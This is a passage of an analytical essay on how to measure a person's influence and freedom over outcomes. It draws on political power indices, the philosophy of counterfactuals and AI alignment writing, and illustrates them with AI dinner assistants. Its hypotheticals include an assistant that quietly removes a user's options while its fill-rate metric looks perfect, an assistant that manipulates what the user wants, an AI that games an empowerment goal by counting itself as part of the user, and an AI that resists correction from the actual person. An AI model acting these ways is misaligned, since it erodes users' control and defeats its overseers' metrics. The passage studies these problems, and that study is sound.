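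Causing an outcome is therefore different from having influence over it. Ana's influence depends on how often Ben presses his button, even if nothing about her or her own button changes. If Ben presses every evening, Ana's influence is 1 − 1 = 0, however often her press counts as a cause. If he presses on a random half of evenings, chili is certain when she presses and has a 50% chance when she doesn't, so her influence is 0.5. If he never presses, her influence is 1.

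### One vote among many

Political scientists have worked out how a voter's influence depends on other voters. Their oldest measure, which Lionel Penrose published in 1946, is how often a voter is decisive, meaning that the result would change if she changed her vote. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, writes it as η / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of voters, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the others can vote, and η is the number of those ways that leave her decisive.

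In a majority vote of three people, a voter is decisive only when the other two split. They split in 2 of the 4 ways they can vote, so she scores 2/4, or 1/2. In a vote of five, the other four can vote in 16 ways, and she is decisive in the 6 that split them two against two, so she scores 6/16, or 3/8.

This is the same quantity as before, assuming everyone else votes by tossing a coin. With five voters, the proposal passes with probability 11/16 under do(vote = yes) and 5/16 under do(vote = no), a difference of 6/16.

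In larger groups, the score falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so quadrupling the number of voters halves it. It is about 8% for 101 voters and about 0.08% for a million. The assumption that voters toss coins also makes the score higher. Among 1,001 voters, the chance that the other thousand split evenly is about 2.5% if each is equally likely to vote either way. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes, it is about one in thirty billion. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, add that real votes are rarely independent, because people negotiate and have stable preferences. They still think the assumption is legitimate for some purposes, such as deciding how many votes each country should have in the EU's Council of Ministers, where the rules should not depend on what each government currently wants.

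Suppose Ana's assistant serves a million households. As long as it cooks for each one separately, Ana and every other customer can have full influence over their own dinners. But some decisions apply to all the households at once, such as whether the assistant should try to talk customers out of unhealthy food. If the company settles that by majority vote, Ana's influence over it is about 1 in 1,250 when opinion is evenly divided, and close to zero otherwise. A company that trains one model for all its users makes many such decisions. Any rule that treats users equally will give each of them little influence over these decisions, so a designer who wants to protect individual influence should first look at which decisions have to be shared.

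A group's total influence depends on how it makes decisions. If one of three people decides everything, their influence scores are 1, 0 and 0, for a total of 1. Under majority rule, each person scores 1/2, for a total of 1.5. An AI that maximised its principal's influence over shared decisions would let the principal decide everything, while one that maximised the sum of everyone's influence would prefer majority rule.

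### Getting one's way without influence

Someone with little influence may still get what she wants most of the time. In the five-person vote, each voter is on the winning side with probability 11/16, and if the other four always shared her tastes, she would never lose. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, which he defined, according to *Power and Luck* (2012), as a person's chance of getting her way if she makes no effort. He defined decisiveness as how much an effort would raise that chance. He also called power an "inherently counterfactual notion", since it includes the ability to overcome resistance that may never occur.

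When building a measure of influence, it is easy to confuse influence with getting what one wants. In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues proposed an index that rated a player as more powerful the closer outcomes came, on average, to what that player wanted. Napel and Widgrén answered with a story about a group of boys who vote each afternoon on proposals from their leader. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. He tends to like what his brother likes, so he is happier with the results than the boys who vote, and the index rates him as more powerful than they are.

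An AI company could make the same mistake with user satisfaction. If Ana has average tastes, an assistant built for the average customer will please her every night without responding to her at all.

### Should the action vary, or the want?

So far we have varied what Ana does. We could instead vary what she wants and let her actions follow. Alvin Goldman's theory of power involves both wants and actions. In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), Goldman complained that nobody had a framework for stating questions about power precisely. On the account that later writers drew from his work, a person has power over an outcome if there is an action she can take such that, if she wanted the outcome, she would take the action and the outcome would follow, and without the action the outcome would not occur.

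Napel and Widgrén measure a player's power by comparing the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have come about if the player had been different in some way. They distinguish a slip, in which the player does something she didn't mean to do, from a change in what she wants, after which everyone, including her, acts sensibly given that change.

One example shows how much these can differ. Five people vote on a policy that can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and is currently at 0. A chairman makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, which needs four votes to pass. The chairman wants 0.9, and the voters' ideal policies are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. To get four votes, the chairman needs the voter at 0.2, who will accept anything up to 0.4, because 0.4 is no further from 0.2 than the current policy is. So the chairman proposes 0.4, and it passes.

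If any of the four who vote yes voted no by mistake, the proposal would fail and the policy would stay at 0. By that standard, all four have the same power. But only the voter at 0.2 would change the outcome by wanting something slightly different. If she wanted 0.21, the chairman could propose 0.42, so the outcome would move twice as far as her wish. Napel and Widgrén average over all possible ideal points, treating each as equally likely, and calculate that a small shift in one voter's wishes moves the policy by 0.15 of the shift, while a small shift in the chairman's moves it by 0.625. A measure based only on the vote would miss the advantage of making the proposal.

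Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler objected in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005) that power is an ability, and that a person's abilities don't depend on what she wants to do with them. The three voters whose small changes of mind do nothing can still sink the proposal, even though they don't want to. Braham and Holler imagine Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner, but it would be absurd to say that he is unable to watch the opera. They conclude that power depends only on the options open to each player and on which combinations of choices lead to which outcomes, so a measure of someone's power should leave out that person's preferences.

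They allow one awkward exception. If Crusoe had a true phobia of Wagner, they would remove the opera from his list of options. In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), Napel and Widgrén replied that aversion turns into phobia by degrees, so there is no principled place to draw the line. The case of the man who couldn't bring himself to take a red sweet raised the same difficulty for the conditional analysis of freedom.

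Their main reply was that Crusoe is a bad example because he is alone. Other people respond to what they think we want, and their responses determine what we can get. What Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he wanted the machine parts and chemicals for. Similarly, a cautious AI might order Ana a set of kitchen knives if it thinks she wants to cook, but refuse if it thinks she wants to hurt someone. So nobody can list her options without saying something about her wants. Braham and Holler returned to the argument in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005).

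Braham and Holler are right that a person shouldn't score higher because she happens to like the result. Steunenberg's index had that fault, but Napel and Widgrén's doesn't, since it measures how the outcome would change if her wants changed. The intervention do(W = chili) likewise sets Ana's want without assuming anything about what she wants tonight. So Braham and Holler's objection is weaker against measures that vary wants over a wide range than against measures that infer power from the wants a person actually has. The AI researcher Max Harms later based a formula for human power on variation in people's values.

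The two measures give different results for the mind-reader. When we vary Ana's request on an evening when she wants pizza, her influence is 0 − 0 = 0, because the mind-reader ignores what she says. When we vary what she wants, her influence is 1 − 0 = 1. The obedient assistant and the persuader score 1 on both measures.

On Goldman's account, Ana has no power over the mind-reader's cooking because none of her actions affect it. Abizadeh would say she does have power over it. He describes a mafia boss whose men work out what he would want and do it before he speaks, and a prophet whose admirers serve her wishes before she is aware of them. Other gangsters and prophets would envy them, so it seems odd to call them powerless. Barry and others treat people in this position as passive beneficiaries. Abizadeh answers that a mere beneficiary would get the same thing whatever she wanted. A city's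 pipes bring clean water to people who want it, but would still bring water if they preferred another drink. By this test, Ana is a mere beneficiary of the fixed assistant, which would do the same thing whatever she wanted, but she has power over the mind-reader's cooking because it depends on her wishes.

Abizadeh counts some cases as power that do(W) would not. He imagines the owner of a small business who can't move it abroad because of his family. The government keeps taxes low because it fears that other owners will leave. If business conditions changed so that all the owners, including him, wanted better schools and higher taxes, the government would raise taxes. Abizadeh counts this as power because the owner gets what he wants in both cases. But if we intervene on his wishes alone, so that he disagrees with the other owners, taxes stay where they are. His wishes match the tax rate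 only because both depend on business conditions. By the interventional measure, he is in the same position as the little brother.

### Having influence and using it

A person or group can have a power without ever using it, just as a grain of salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Braham and Holler point out that the US Congress has the power to override a president's veto by a two-thirds majority even under a president who never vetoes anything. The political theorist Peter Morriss calls the view that equates power with its use the "exercise fallacy". John Stuart Mill thought it unjust that the law gave him so much power over his wife, but as Abizadeh says, he had that power even if he refused to use it.

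People can also use influence without changing anything. Abizadeh adapts Goldman's example of a farmer with a machine that can start rain but can't stop it. She needs rain today and plans to switch the machine on if the sky stays clear. It rains, so she leaves the machine off. Abizadeh holds that she ensured rain, although she didn't cause it. If we measure influence by comparing interventions, she has none over today's weather, because it rains whatever she does, though she would have full influence on a dry day.

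Even if Ana orders pizza from the obedient assistant every night for years, her influence over dinner is still 1. If the assistant notices the pattern and stops buying chilies, her influence falls to 0 because dinner no longer depends on what she orders, even though she keeps eating the same pizza and every order she places is filled. If the company judges the assistant by the share of orders it fills, its score will not change, and the company will save a little on groceries.

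## Why another agent's counterfactuals are harder than one's own

Measuring Ana's influence requires working out what would follow from choices she didn't make. Ana does this herself when she decides what to do. tailcalled argued that an AI has a different task if it is to respect her freedom.

When Ana thinks "if I ask for chili, I'll get chili", she uses a decision counterfactual, which is about the reasoner's own action. The assistant's decision counterfactuals are about what it might do, such as "if I cook pizza, she'll be pleased". To the assistant, Ana's choice is a fact about the world, so "if she had asked for chili" is a world counterfactual. The methods an AI uses to choose its own actions therefore don't supply the counterfactuals that define Ana's freedom.

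Any planner has to reason about many things besides its own actions, so the conclusion may seem hasty. But suppose the assistant can adopt one of four rules, and Ana can make one of two requests. Each entry gives the resulting meal.

| Assistant's rule | Ana asks for chili | Ana asks for pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Serve what she asks for | chili | pizza |
| Always serve pizza | pizza | pizza |
| Always serve chili | chili | chili |
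| Serve the other dish | pizza | chili |

The assistant chooses a rule by comparing rows, but to judge Ana's freedom it would have to compare the two columns within a row. If it is sure that she will ask for pizza, it needs only the right-hand column, where the first two rules tie even though she has full influence under one and none under the other. If it is unsure, it has to fill in both columns, weight them by their probabilities and add them up, but it never needs to check whether they differ.

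The assistant also needs to know which options Ana has. For example, tailcalled can drink the tea on tailcalled's own table, but an agent in another building would be wrong to count that tea among its options. Likewise, the assistant can't assume that Ana's options are the same as its own.

The effects of another agent's actions are also harder to learn. An AI can find out what its own actions do by trying them. For example, it can serve chili on randomly chosen evenings and see the effect. But it can't make Ana ask for chili on randomly chosen evenings without taking the choice away from her, so it mostly has to draw conclusions from what she does.

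### When a request is evidence but not a cause

Suppose an assistant ignores requests and serves chili on cold days, which are half of all days, and pizza on warm ones. Ana also prefers chili in cold weather, and asks for it on 90% of cold days and 10% of warm ones. In 100 days she asks for chili 50 times, and gets it on the 45 of those days that are cold. She also gets pizza on 45 of the 50 days when she asks for it.

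A second AI audits the household, using a log that lists requests and meals but not temperatures. It calculates that P(chili | she asks for chili) = 0.9 and P(chili | she asks for pizza) = 0.1. If it treats the difference as the effect of her request, it will estimate her influence at 0.8. But intervening on her request doesn't change the weather, so P(chili | do(ask for chili)) and P(chili | do(ask for pizza)) are both 0.5, and her influence is zero. An assistant that followed orders but got a random 10% of them wrong would produce the same statistics, and in that case her influence would be 0.8.

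If the log included temperatures, the auditor could correct the mistake. On cold days chili arrives whichever dish Ana asks for, and on warm days it never does. Averaging over the weather gives a chili probability of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both requests. This works because Ana sometimes asked for pizza on cold days, and because temperature is the only thing that affects both her requests and the cooking. Real people's choices also depend on moods, smells and conversations that nobody records.

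Ana wouldn't make the auditor's mistake, because she knows whether it is cold when she orders. Given that it is cold, the probability of chili is 1 whether she conditions on a request or intervenes on it. This example suggests why, as tailcalled observed, conditioning and intervening often give the same result for a person's own decisions. By the time someone decides, they usually know the facts that their decision would be evidence of, while an observer often doesn't.

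The observer still needs the evidence. A helpful assistant should infer from a request for chili that Ana may be cold, and perhaps turn up the heating. It also has to work out what her request would bring about if the weather were the same. Fernandes argues in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that we should separate the counterfactuals we use for control from those we use for reasoning about evidence. On this view, standard accounts in the style of David Lewis have problems because they use one relation for both purposes.

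### Choosing what to vary

Even with the right kind of counterfactual, "if Ana had chosen differently" doesn't specify what we should change. It could be tonight's request, what she wants, her policy for making requests, or the whole person.

The assistant noticed that Ana always orders pizza and stopped buying chilies. If we change only tonight's request, she still gets pizza, because there are no chilies in the house. If we change her policy, so that she has ordered chili every Friday since January, the assistant has kept buying chilies and she can have chili tonight. The choice of counterfactual therefore determines whether we conclude that Ana has no influence or full influence.

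In a later post in the series that Everitt and colleagues introduced, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give each variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. This lets them distinguish changes an agent can adapt its policy to from those it can't. In their example, Mr Jones runs his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. He could adapt his watering policy if someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs less water, but not if a one-off change in the grass came after he had settled on the policy.

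A test of Ana's freedom to have chili tonight should vary tonight's request, since it is little help to her now that she could have had chili by ordering differently since January. But that test leaves out her influence over anyone who acts on a prediction of what she will do. Suppose an assistant runs a detailed simulation of Ana at five o'clock and starts cooking whatever the simulated Ana orders. By seven, changing what the real Ana says makes no difference to dinner, but changing how she decides would change both her and the simulation, and therefore what the assistant cooks.

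Ordinary causal diagrams are awkward when one agent simulates another. In the podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant says that in such cases we want some variables to be abstract copies of others, and that Pearl's approach doesn't handle this well. A modeller can draw Ana's policy as a common cause of her order and the simulated one, but only if they know about the simulation.

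A broader counterfactual varies the whole person. The equivalent is natural for an AI developer, who can replace the entire program, and tailcalled suggests treating the future as a function of the code. For Ana, this would mean asking what would happen if anyone at all were sitting in her chair. A trained chef would walk into the kitchen and make chili, and a locksmith would get past a locked pantry door, but Ana can do neither. tailcalled recommends taking other people's personalities, goals and abilities into account, which rules out the chef and the locksmith. However, if we hold everything about Ana fixed, including tonight's mood and appetite, she can only order pizza. A designer therefore has to hold some of her traits fixed and vary others, and as we saw with Robinson Crusoe's phobia of Wagner, it is hard to decide which.

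### Where the person ends

Varying only Ana's choices also requires a line between Ana and the rest of the world. Garrabrant developed a theory in which whoever describes the situation chooses where to draw that line. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of options for an agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that takes one of each and gives the resulting world. Any table with options as rows and environments as columns is a frame. The paper assumes, without trying to explain it, that the agent can choose freely from A.

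The table of the assistant's rules is a frame in which the assistant is the agent and Ana is its environment. If we swap the rows and columns, we get Ana's frame, in which her two requests are the options and the assistant's four rules are the environment.

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines an agent as controlling a fact if the agent can both *ensure* and *prevent* it. An agent can ensure a fact if at least one of its options makes the fact true in every state of the environment, and can prevent it if at least one option makes it false in every state. Under all four rules, Ana controls what she asks for but not what she eats, because neither request guarantees chili or rules it out. If we delete every rule except "serve what she asks for", she controls what she eats too.

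So whether Ana has control depends on which environments we include. Pettit would insist on including the one in which the assistant refuses her, even if it never will. The definition can also be stricter than Pettit's view. Garrabrant adds to one example the possibility that a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because none of their options ensures anything about a world in which they never existed. Garrabrant has an operation for assuming the meteor away, but someone has to decide which disasters to exclude in this way. The probabilistic measure of influence is less strict, because an unlikely disaster lowers the score only slightly.

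Garrabrant also defines a fact as observable if the agent can make its behaviour depend on it. He proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no fact is both controllable and observable in the same frame. "Ana asks for chili" is controllable in Ana's frame and observable in the assistant's. This formalizes tailcalled's point that when we move from Ana's position to the assistant's, her choice changes from something the agent decides into something the agent reacts to.

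The theory lets us draw the line between an agent and its environment almost anywhere. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we can treat a corporation as one agent, or treat its sales and finance departments as agents, or each employee. Suppose Ana's phone drafts her dinner orders from her past choices, and she usually taps "send". If the phone is part of Ana, an update that changes its drafts changes her choices, but if the phone is part of her environment, the same update interferes with them. *Boundaries vs Frames* proposes "thick" boundaries, which belong to both the inside and the outside. That describes the phone quite well but doesn't settle whether the update interfered with her choices.

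It is more dangerous to draw the line around both Ana and her assistant. One of Garrabrant's operations combines two agents into a team that can do anything they could do together. As a team, Ana and her assistant control dinner completely, even if the assistant makes every decision. An AI whose goal was to expand Ana's options could therefore satisfy it by counting itself as part of Ana. The mathematics permits this, so the designers would have to rule it out.

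### Could she have chosen otherwise?

A further difficulty applies to every choice, one's own included. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that they and the initial conditions of the universe together settled that Ana would ask for pizza. If she had asked for chili, something else must have been different too. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, begins from two statements that both seem true:

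- If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
- If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would not have been different.

A deterministic universe with the same laws and the same beginning always runs the same way, so a different choice would require different laws or a different beginning. Lewis accepted that a small "miracle" would have violated the actual laws. Dorr instead holds that the beginning would have been different, at least for ordinary counterfactuals. One could also deny that anything would have been different, but then nothing would depend on anyone's choices, and all of Ana's assistants would leave her equally without influence.

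Gallow uses a pair of bets to show a problem with Lewis's answer. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever violates them. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Obviously you should take A. But if Lewis is right, B is the correct choice under causal decision theory, on which you should choose the act that would bring about the best outcome. If you are going to take A and win $10, then had you taken B, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you are going to take B and win $1, then had you taken A, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. B looks better by a dollar either way. A bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr.

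Gallow's solution uses causal models. A counterfactual is true if it holds in some correct model after we set the relevant variable directly. In a model that contains your choice and either the laws or the initial conditions, but not both, changing the choice leaves the other variable the same. No correct model contains all three, because they can't vary independently of one another. We can therefore accept that the laws would have been the same, and accept that the initial conditions would have been the same, without concluding that *both* would have been the same together.

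The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* makes eleven objections to Gallow's account. One is that it should be possible to combine two correct partial models of the world's causal structure into a larger one. Another is that, under the account, you should accept a bet that the laws hold and a bet that the initial conditions are what you think they are, but there is no verdict on a single bet that depends on both, which seems a serious drawback.

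This dispute doesn't affect the example of Ana's dinner. With the obedient assistant, "if she had asked for chili, she would have got chili" is true whether the different request would have come from a tiny miracle in her brain or from a slightly different start to the universe that still led to the same kitchen. Gallow's method gives the same answer. The accounts give different answers about bets on physics, whereas an assistant needs to model what happens in the kitchen.

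Chris Leong's *The Nature of Counterfactuals* raises a problem that doesn't depend on determinism. Leong asks why we don't use crazy counterfactuals, such as "if I publish this post, the world will explode". The natural answer is that agents who reasoned like that would do badly, but "would do badly" is itself a counterfactual, and evaluating it requires deciding which worlds are possible. An agent that starts with a particular set of possible worlds will usually conclude that agents using the same set make the best decisions. Leong accepts this circularity, and thinks any justification must either be circular or stop somewhere without support.

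An AI could be caught in such a circle about Ana. If it never treats "Ana refuses" as possible, it won't plan for her refusal, and its plans will look fine by its own standards. Experience can break the circle where the AI can test its predictions. For example, someone can swap Ana's order slip and see what the kitchen does. But nobody can rerun last Tuesday with Ana making a different decision, so we can only use the model to estimate what would have happened.

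### The argument from better prediction

Determinism matters more if the AI can trace the causes. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that human ideas of freedom and influence rest on a mistake, which a sufficiently good predictor will stop making.

He first argues that people often treat their own feelings as properties of things, so that a birthday seems exciting in itself. When they do this with surprise, unpredictability seems to be a property of other people rather than a result of the observer's own ignorance. They then picture a self whose wants cause things but have no causes, so any explanation of those wants seems to take away some of the self's freedom. For example, someone who learns that an empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that makes people hungry, may feel a little controlled by it.

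Byrnes thinks that our ideas of empowerment, agency, manipulation and corrigibility all depend on this picture. People are empowered when their uncaused will can bring about what they want. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we trace the event back past you to Bob's will, and treat you as his instrument. A corrigible AI lets important things happen because of its supervisor's will and not its own.

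But no such will exists. A capable AI will tend to acquire accurate concepts, and its goals will be defined in terms of them. As its model of a person improves, it will see her decisions, and even her deepest desires, as results of her biology and circumstances, including circumstances it can change. A programmer debugging an interface doesn't wonder how to let the software fulfil itself, and Byrnes suspects that advanced AIs will come to see people in much the same way.

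People who know some neuroscience still treat each other as free, and Byrnes considers whether an AI could do the same. He draws a comparison with the moon, which seems to follow him when he walks at night. This illusion wouldn't stop him from plotting lunar trajectories for NASA, because he would calculate them with physics. He thinks the comparison is discouraging for AI, which would plan using its accurate model of people while its concern for their freedom stayed attached to the illusion. He also observes that people who become good at influencing others tend to keep doing it and call it something more flattering. He tentatively concludes that none of these concepts has a "True Name", a definition precise enough to build into a powerful AI, or at least none that would be useful for alignment.

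This is a serious argument, but it affects some of the definitions much more than others. Suppose an AI can predict Ana's order correctly on 999 evenings out of 1,000. It can still calculate M under do(S = chili), because the answer depends on how the meal responds to the request, not on what caused the request. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that an agent needs options, which they call degrees of freedom after the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but its choice doesn't have to be uncaused or unpredictable. The decision only has to be a variable with more than one possible value. In the cold-day example, knowing more about the causes of Ana's choice improved the estimate of her influence.

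Better prediction may still weaken an AI's reasons to preserve that influence. The assistant that stopped buying chilies lost nothing, because it still filled every order. If it had been scored on Ana's influence over dinner, its score would have dropped to zero. So the remedy is to put the counterfactual into the goal explicitly. However, Byrnes, who works on AI designs modelled on the human brain, says he doesn't know how to give such an AI a goal that abstract.

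Byrnes's argument applies most strongly to Ana's inclination, U. The model gave U no causes, in effect treating it as an uncaused will, which made it easy to blame the persuader. But U does have causes, including her upbringing, last week's advertisements and a year of dinners cooked by the assistant. A better model would include all of these, and there might then be no natural point at which outside influence stops and Ana begins.

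### Can the concepts be rescued?

Compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be real, would say that Byrnes has refuted only a naive picture of freedom. The philosopher Christian List argues that "could have done otherwise" applies at the level where we describe people as agents. "Ana is at home, hungry, at seven o'clock" fits an enormous number of arrangements of atoms. Each arrangement might lead to only one order, but some lead to chili and others to pizza, so both are open to her at the level of that description. Cartesian frames can represent this, since Garrabrant and colleagues define a mapping from detailed worlds to coarser ones that leave out details such as the colour of someone's socks. The coarse description stays true however much the AI knows, but Byrnes worries that an AI which knows more will have no reason to plan with it.

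In the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter argued that wanting doesn't need an uncaused will either. In control theory, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero, and we can still ask what caused it to do so. Byrnes replied that a muddled everyday concept can have a well-defined neighbour that captures much of it, and that arguing over whether the two are "really" the same is pointless. He mentioned that Dennett defended compatibilism in a 1984 book, then wrote in a 2015 preface that perhaps he should have dropped the term "free will" altogether. Both sides accept that precise substitutes exist, but they disagree about whether any of them can separate good ways of changing someone's goals from bad ones, as Byrnes needs.

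An observer who can't predict an agent's actions may still be able to predict the outcome from the agent's goals. In Abram Demski's *Vingean Agency* (2022), Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't predict her moves, but he can predict that she will get what she wants, so he understands her purely through her goals. Demski points out that this kind of agency disappears if Bob becomes smarter than Alice and can work out her moves in advance. *Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a similar spectrum, from predicting a target by its goals to simulating it.

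A commenter on Demski's post didn't see why disappearing should be a problem. We can explain why a helium balloon rises by the density of the gas or by adding up the forces from all the individual molecules, and the second explanation doesn't make the first wrong. Demski also says he knows how ants find the food in his house, but still finds it easier to assume that they will.

That defends the concept but makes it a poor basis for human freedom. Ana would lose her standing as the AI improved, as she would under Moore's appeal to unpredictability. Byrnes also objects that if an AI brainwashed him into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he pursued them with a clever plan, he would still be a Vingean agent. The concept identifies agents by how they pursue their goals, and the brainwashing happened before he started pursuing this one.

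In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that general intelligence works by splitting problems into subproblems and handing them to copies of the same problem-solver. A copy could often do better on its own subproblem by taking over the others and turning them to its task. If this happened all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated, so any capable planner built this way must have some arrangement that stops its parts from manipulating one another. If most such planners naturally arrive at the same arrangement, it might be the precise concept that Byrnes thinks doesn't exist. Wentworth calls his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't indicate what the arrangement is.

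Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He compares planning to looking at a large painting one patch at a time while keeping the rest in mind. Someone drying a sweater for a night out still remembers that she wants to look nice. One commenter pointed out that people do get so caught up in a subgoal that they forget why they wanted it. Another thought the puzzle remains even if the mind does one thing at a time. People set reminders to make their future selves buy food, but they don't consider making themselves sick so they'll be hungrier at the shop.

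If Wentworth is right, precise non-manipulation is possible at least inside a planner, but it may not carry over to people. One commenter suggested that a part of the planner might avoid manipulation simply because its version of the problem includes actions like "turn left at the light" and leaves out actions like "brainwash myself". An AI that talks to people can't work from such a short list, since almost anything it says might change what they want. The goal that needs protecting may also be unformed, because a sub-planner receives a complete goal before it starts work, whereas Ana may not know what she wants for dinner until she has talked it over with the assistant.

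## When the AI can change what the person wants

The persuader fails only one of the three interventions on Ana, do(U = chili), which changes what she was inclined to want before the persuader talked her into wanting pizza. So perhaps we should judge an assistant by whether dinner depends on that earlier inclination, the one she had before the assistant spoke to her.

But good advice breaks the same link. Suppose another assistant, the adviser, reads that the local shop's chilies are contaminated. It tells Ana, and she decides to have pizza. That evening do(U = chili) leads to pizza, as it does with the persuader.

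Testing an earlier inclination doesn't help. Ana's inclination has causes of its own, so we could vary what she was inclined to eat last week, or before she bought the assistant, or even as a toddler. Going further back catches more persuasion, but it also treats more of what she has learned since then as interference.

Adding a variable F, for whether the chilies are contaminated, does separate the adviser from the persuader. Under do(F = safe), the adviser has nothing to warn Ana about, and Ana gets chili if she was leaning towards it. The persuader talks her into pizza either way. A want that comes from good factual advice therefore depends on the facts. But this test is little use when the persuader says only true things and leaves out everything in chili's favour, or when Ana and the assistant are discussing whether to eat meat at all, which no single fact settles.

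In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews ways to distinguish advice from manipulation. He finds none that he could build into the kind of AI he works on, though some are better than others.

### What she would have wanted without the AI

Max Harms, who later defined human power by varying people's values, suggested a stopgap. We penalise the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would be under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing. If Ana leans towards chili on 40% of evenings, the probability that she wants chili is 0.4 under the null policy and 0 with the persuader, a difference of 0.4. With the obedient assistant, the difference is zero. The penalty applies to every change, so nobody has to decide which changes are good.

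Harms considers this a bad choice because the penalty would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse than Harms admitted, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem, but said he still had no idea how to give his kind of AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

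Harms's distinction allows ordinary information, but it also allows lies. If the assistant falsely tells Ana that the shop has run out of chilies, her plan changes and her terminal values don't, just as if the claim were true. So the penalty needs a separate rule about honesty. It is also unclear whether Ana wants pizza for its own sake or as a means to a pleasant evening. If it is only a means, the persuader has changed only her plan and incurs no penalty.

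The penalty can also discourage an assistant from protecting someone from other people's influence. Suppose that without the assistant, Ana would have spent the evening watching pizza advertisements. An assistant that blocks them makes her wants differ from what they would have been under the null policy, so it is penalized for protecting her, even if she asked it to. A designer could reduce this problem by comparing Ana's wants with what they would be if the assistant paused for a minute. But then an assistant that persuaded her a little each evening would receive almost no penalty.

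### What she would conclude after reflection

Another possible baseline is the conclusion Ana would reach by herself, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. On this view, an AI counsels her when it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her when it moves her away from it. This allows an AI to teach, and it could even tell her about the pigs if she would have come to care about them anyway.

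It would also count a lie as counsel whenever it happened to push Ana in the right direction. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has other doubts. Thinking forever might drive a person mad, and nobody knows what fraction of people would end up with true beliefs. An AI that served Ana's ideal conclusions might also resist correction from the actual Ana. One commenter doubted that human desires, which contradict each other, have a coherent endpoint.

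Two proposals from the comments don't require a single endpoint. One uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should generally trust their own future opinions, with obvious exceptions such as opinions they form when drunk or after somebody has deceived them about their memories. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if it respects this principle. Many people refuse heroin even though they predict that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Ana could judge a conversation the same way before having it. However, the commenter says that "legitimate" is only a convenient term, and that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

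The other proposal comes from a commenter who attributed it, with low confidence, to the Alignment Research Center. An AI would take an action only if the person's long-term future selves approved of it on the whole, including the selves from futures in which the AI did something else. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want a world full of paperclips. Ana would be delighted with it after seeing it. But in most of her possible futures she never sees it, and there she can ask an honest AI what it would have led to. In nearly all of those futures she objects, so the AI doesn't show her the advertisement.

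This is a clever use of counterfactuals, because the one version of Ana whom the AI has changed can't outvote the rest. But the result depends on how much weight each version gets. Suppose a single experience would make her care much more about cats than about dogs, and the AI can either provide it or not. Her values end up about halfway between the two futures only if both get equal weight. The commenter thought that deferring only to future humans would probably produce garbage with extremely capable AIs, though it might work well enough before AIs become that capable.

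### Informing without aiming at a result

The proposals so far need a standard for what Ana should end up wanting. We could instead restrict what the AI aims at, so that it gives her relevant information and is indifferent to what she wants afterwards. Byrnes says that this fits human intuitions well. A commenter suggested checking whether we need to know about the listener to predict what they will end up wanting. We do if the AI is giving counsel, but not if it is set on making people want pink ponies, because it will then tailor its arguments until every listener wants them. This is the do(U = chili) test again, and it has the same weakness, since an honest warning about contaminated chilies would also lead almost everyone to the same dinner.

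Byrnes objects that an AI can't explain new and difficult ideas unless it cares whether people understand them. He wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, then notice where people are confused and find better ways to explain. An AI that does this is optimising for what people end up believing, and beliefs are hard to separate from wants. He expects an AI that is indifferent to whether people understand to be incomprehensible and unhelpful.

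One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without steering them toward a particular conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of bias, the AI would not try to change their minds. This seems to be the best version of the idea. Examiners similarly check that a student can state the case for and against a claim, and ignore which side she takes. But the AI would still choose which arguments to teach, and that choice can determine what people conclude.

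### Giving the AI no credit for changed wants

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, formalize indifference mathematically. They call part of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. In a causal diagram, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to its reward. For the persuader, such a path runs from talking to Ana, through what she wants, to a satisfied customer.

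A path-specific objective removes this incentive by scoring each action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under some default action:

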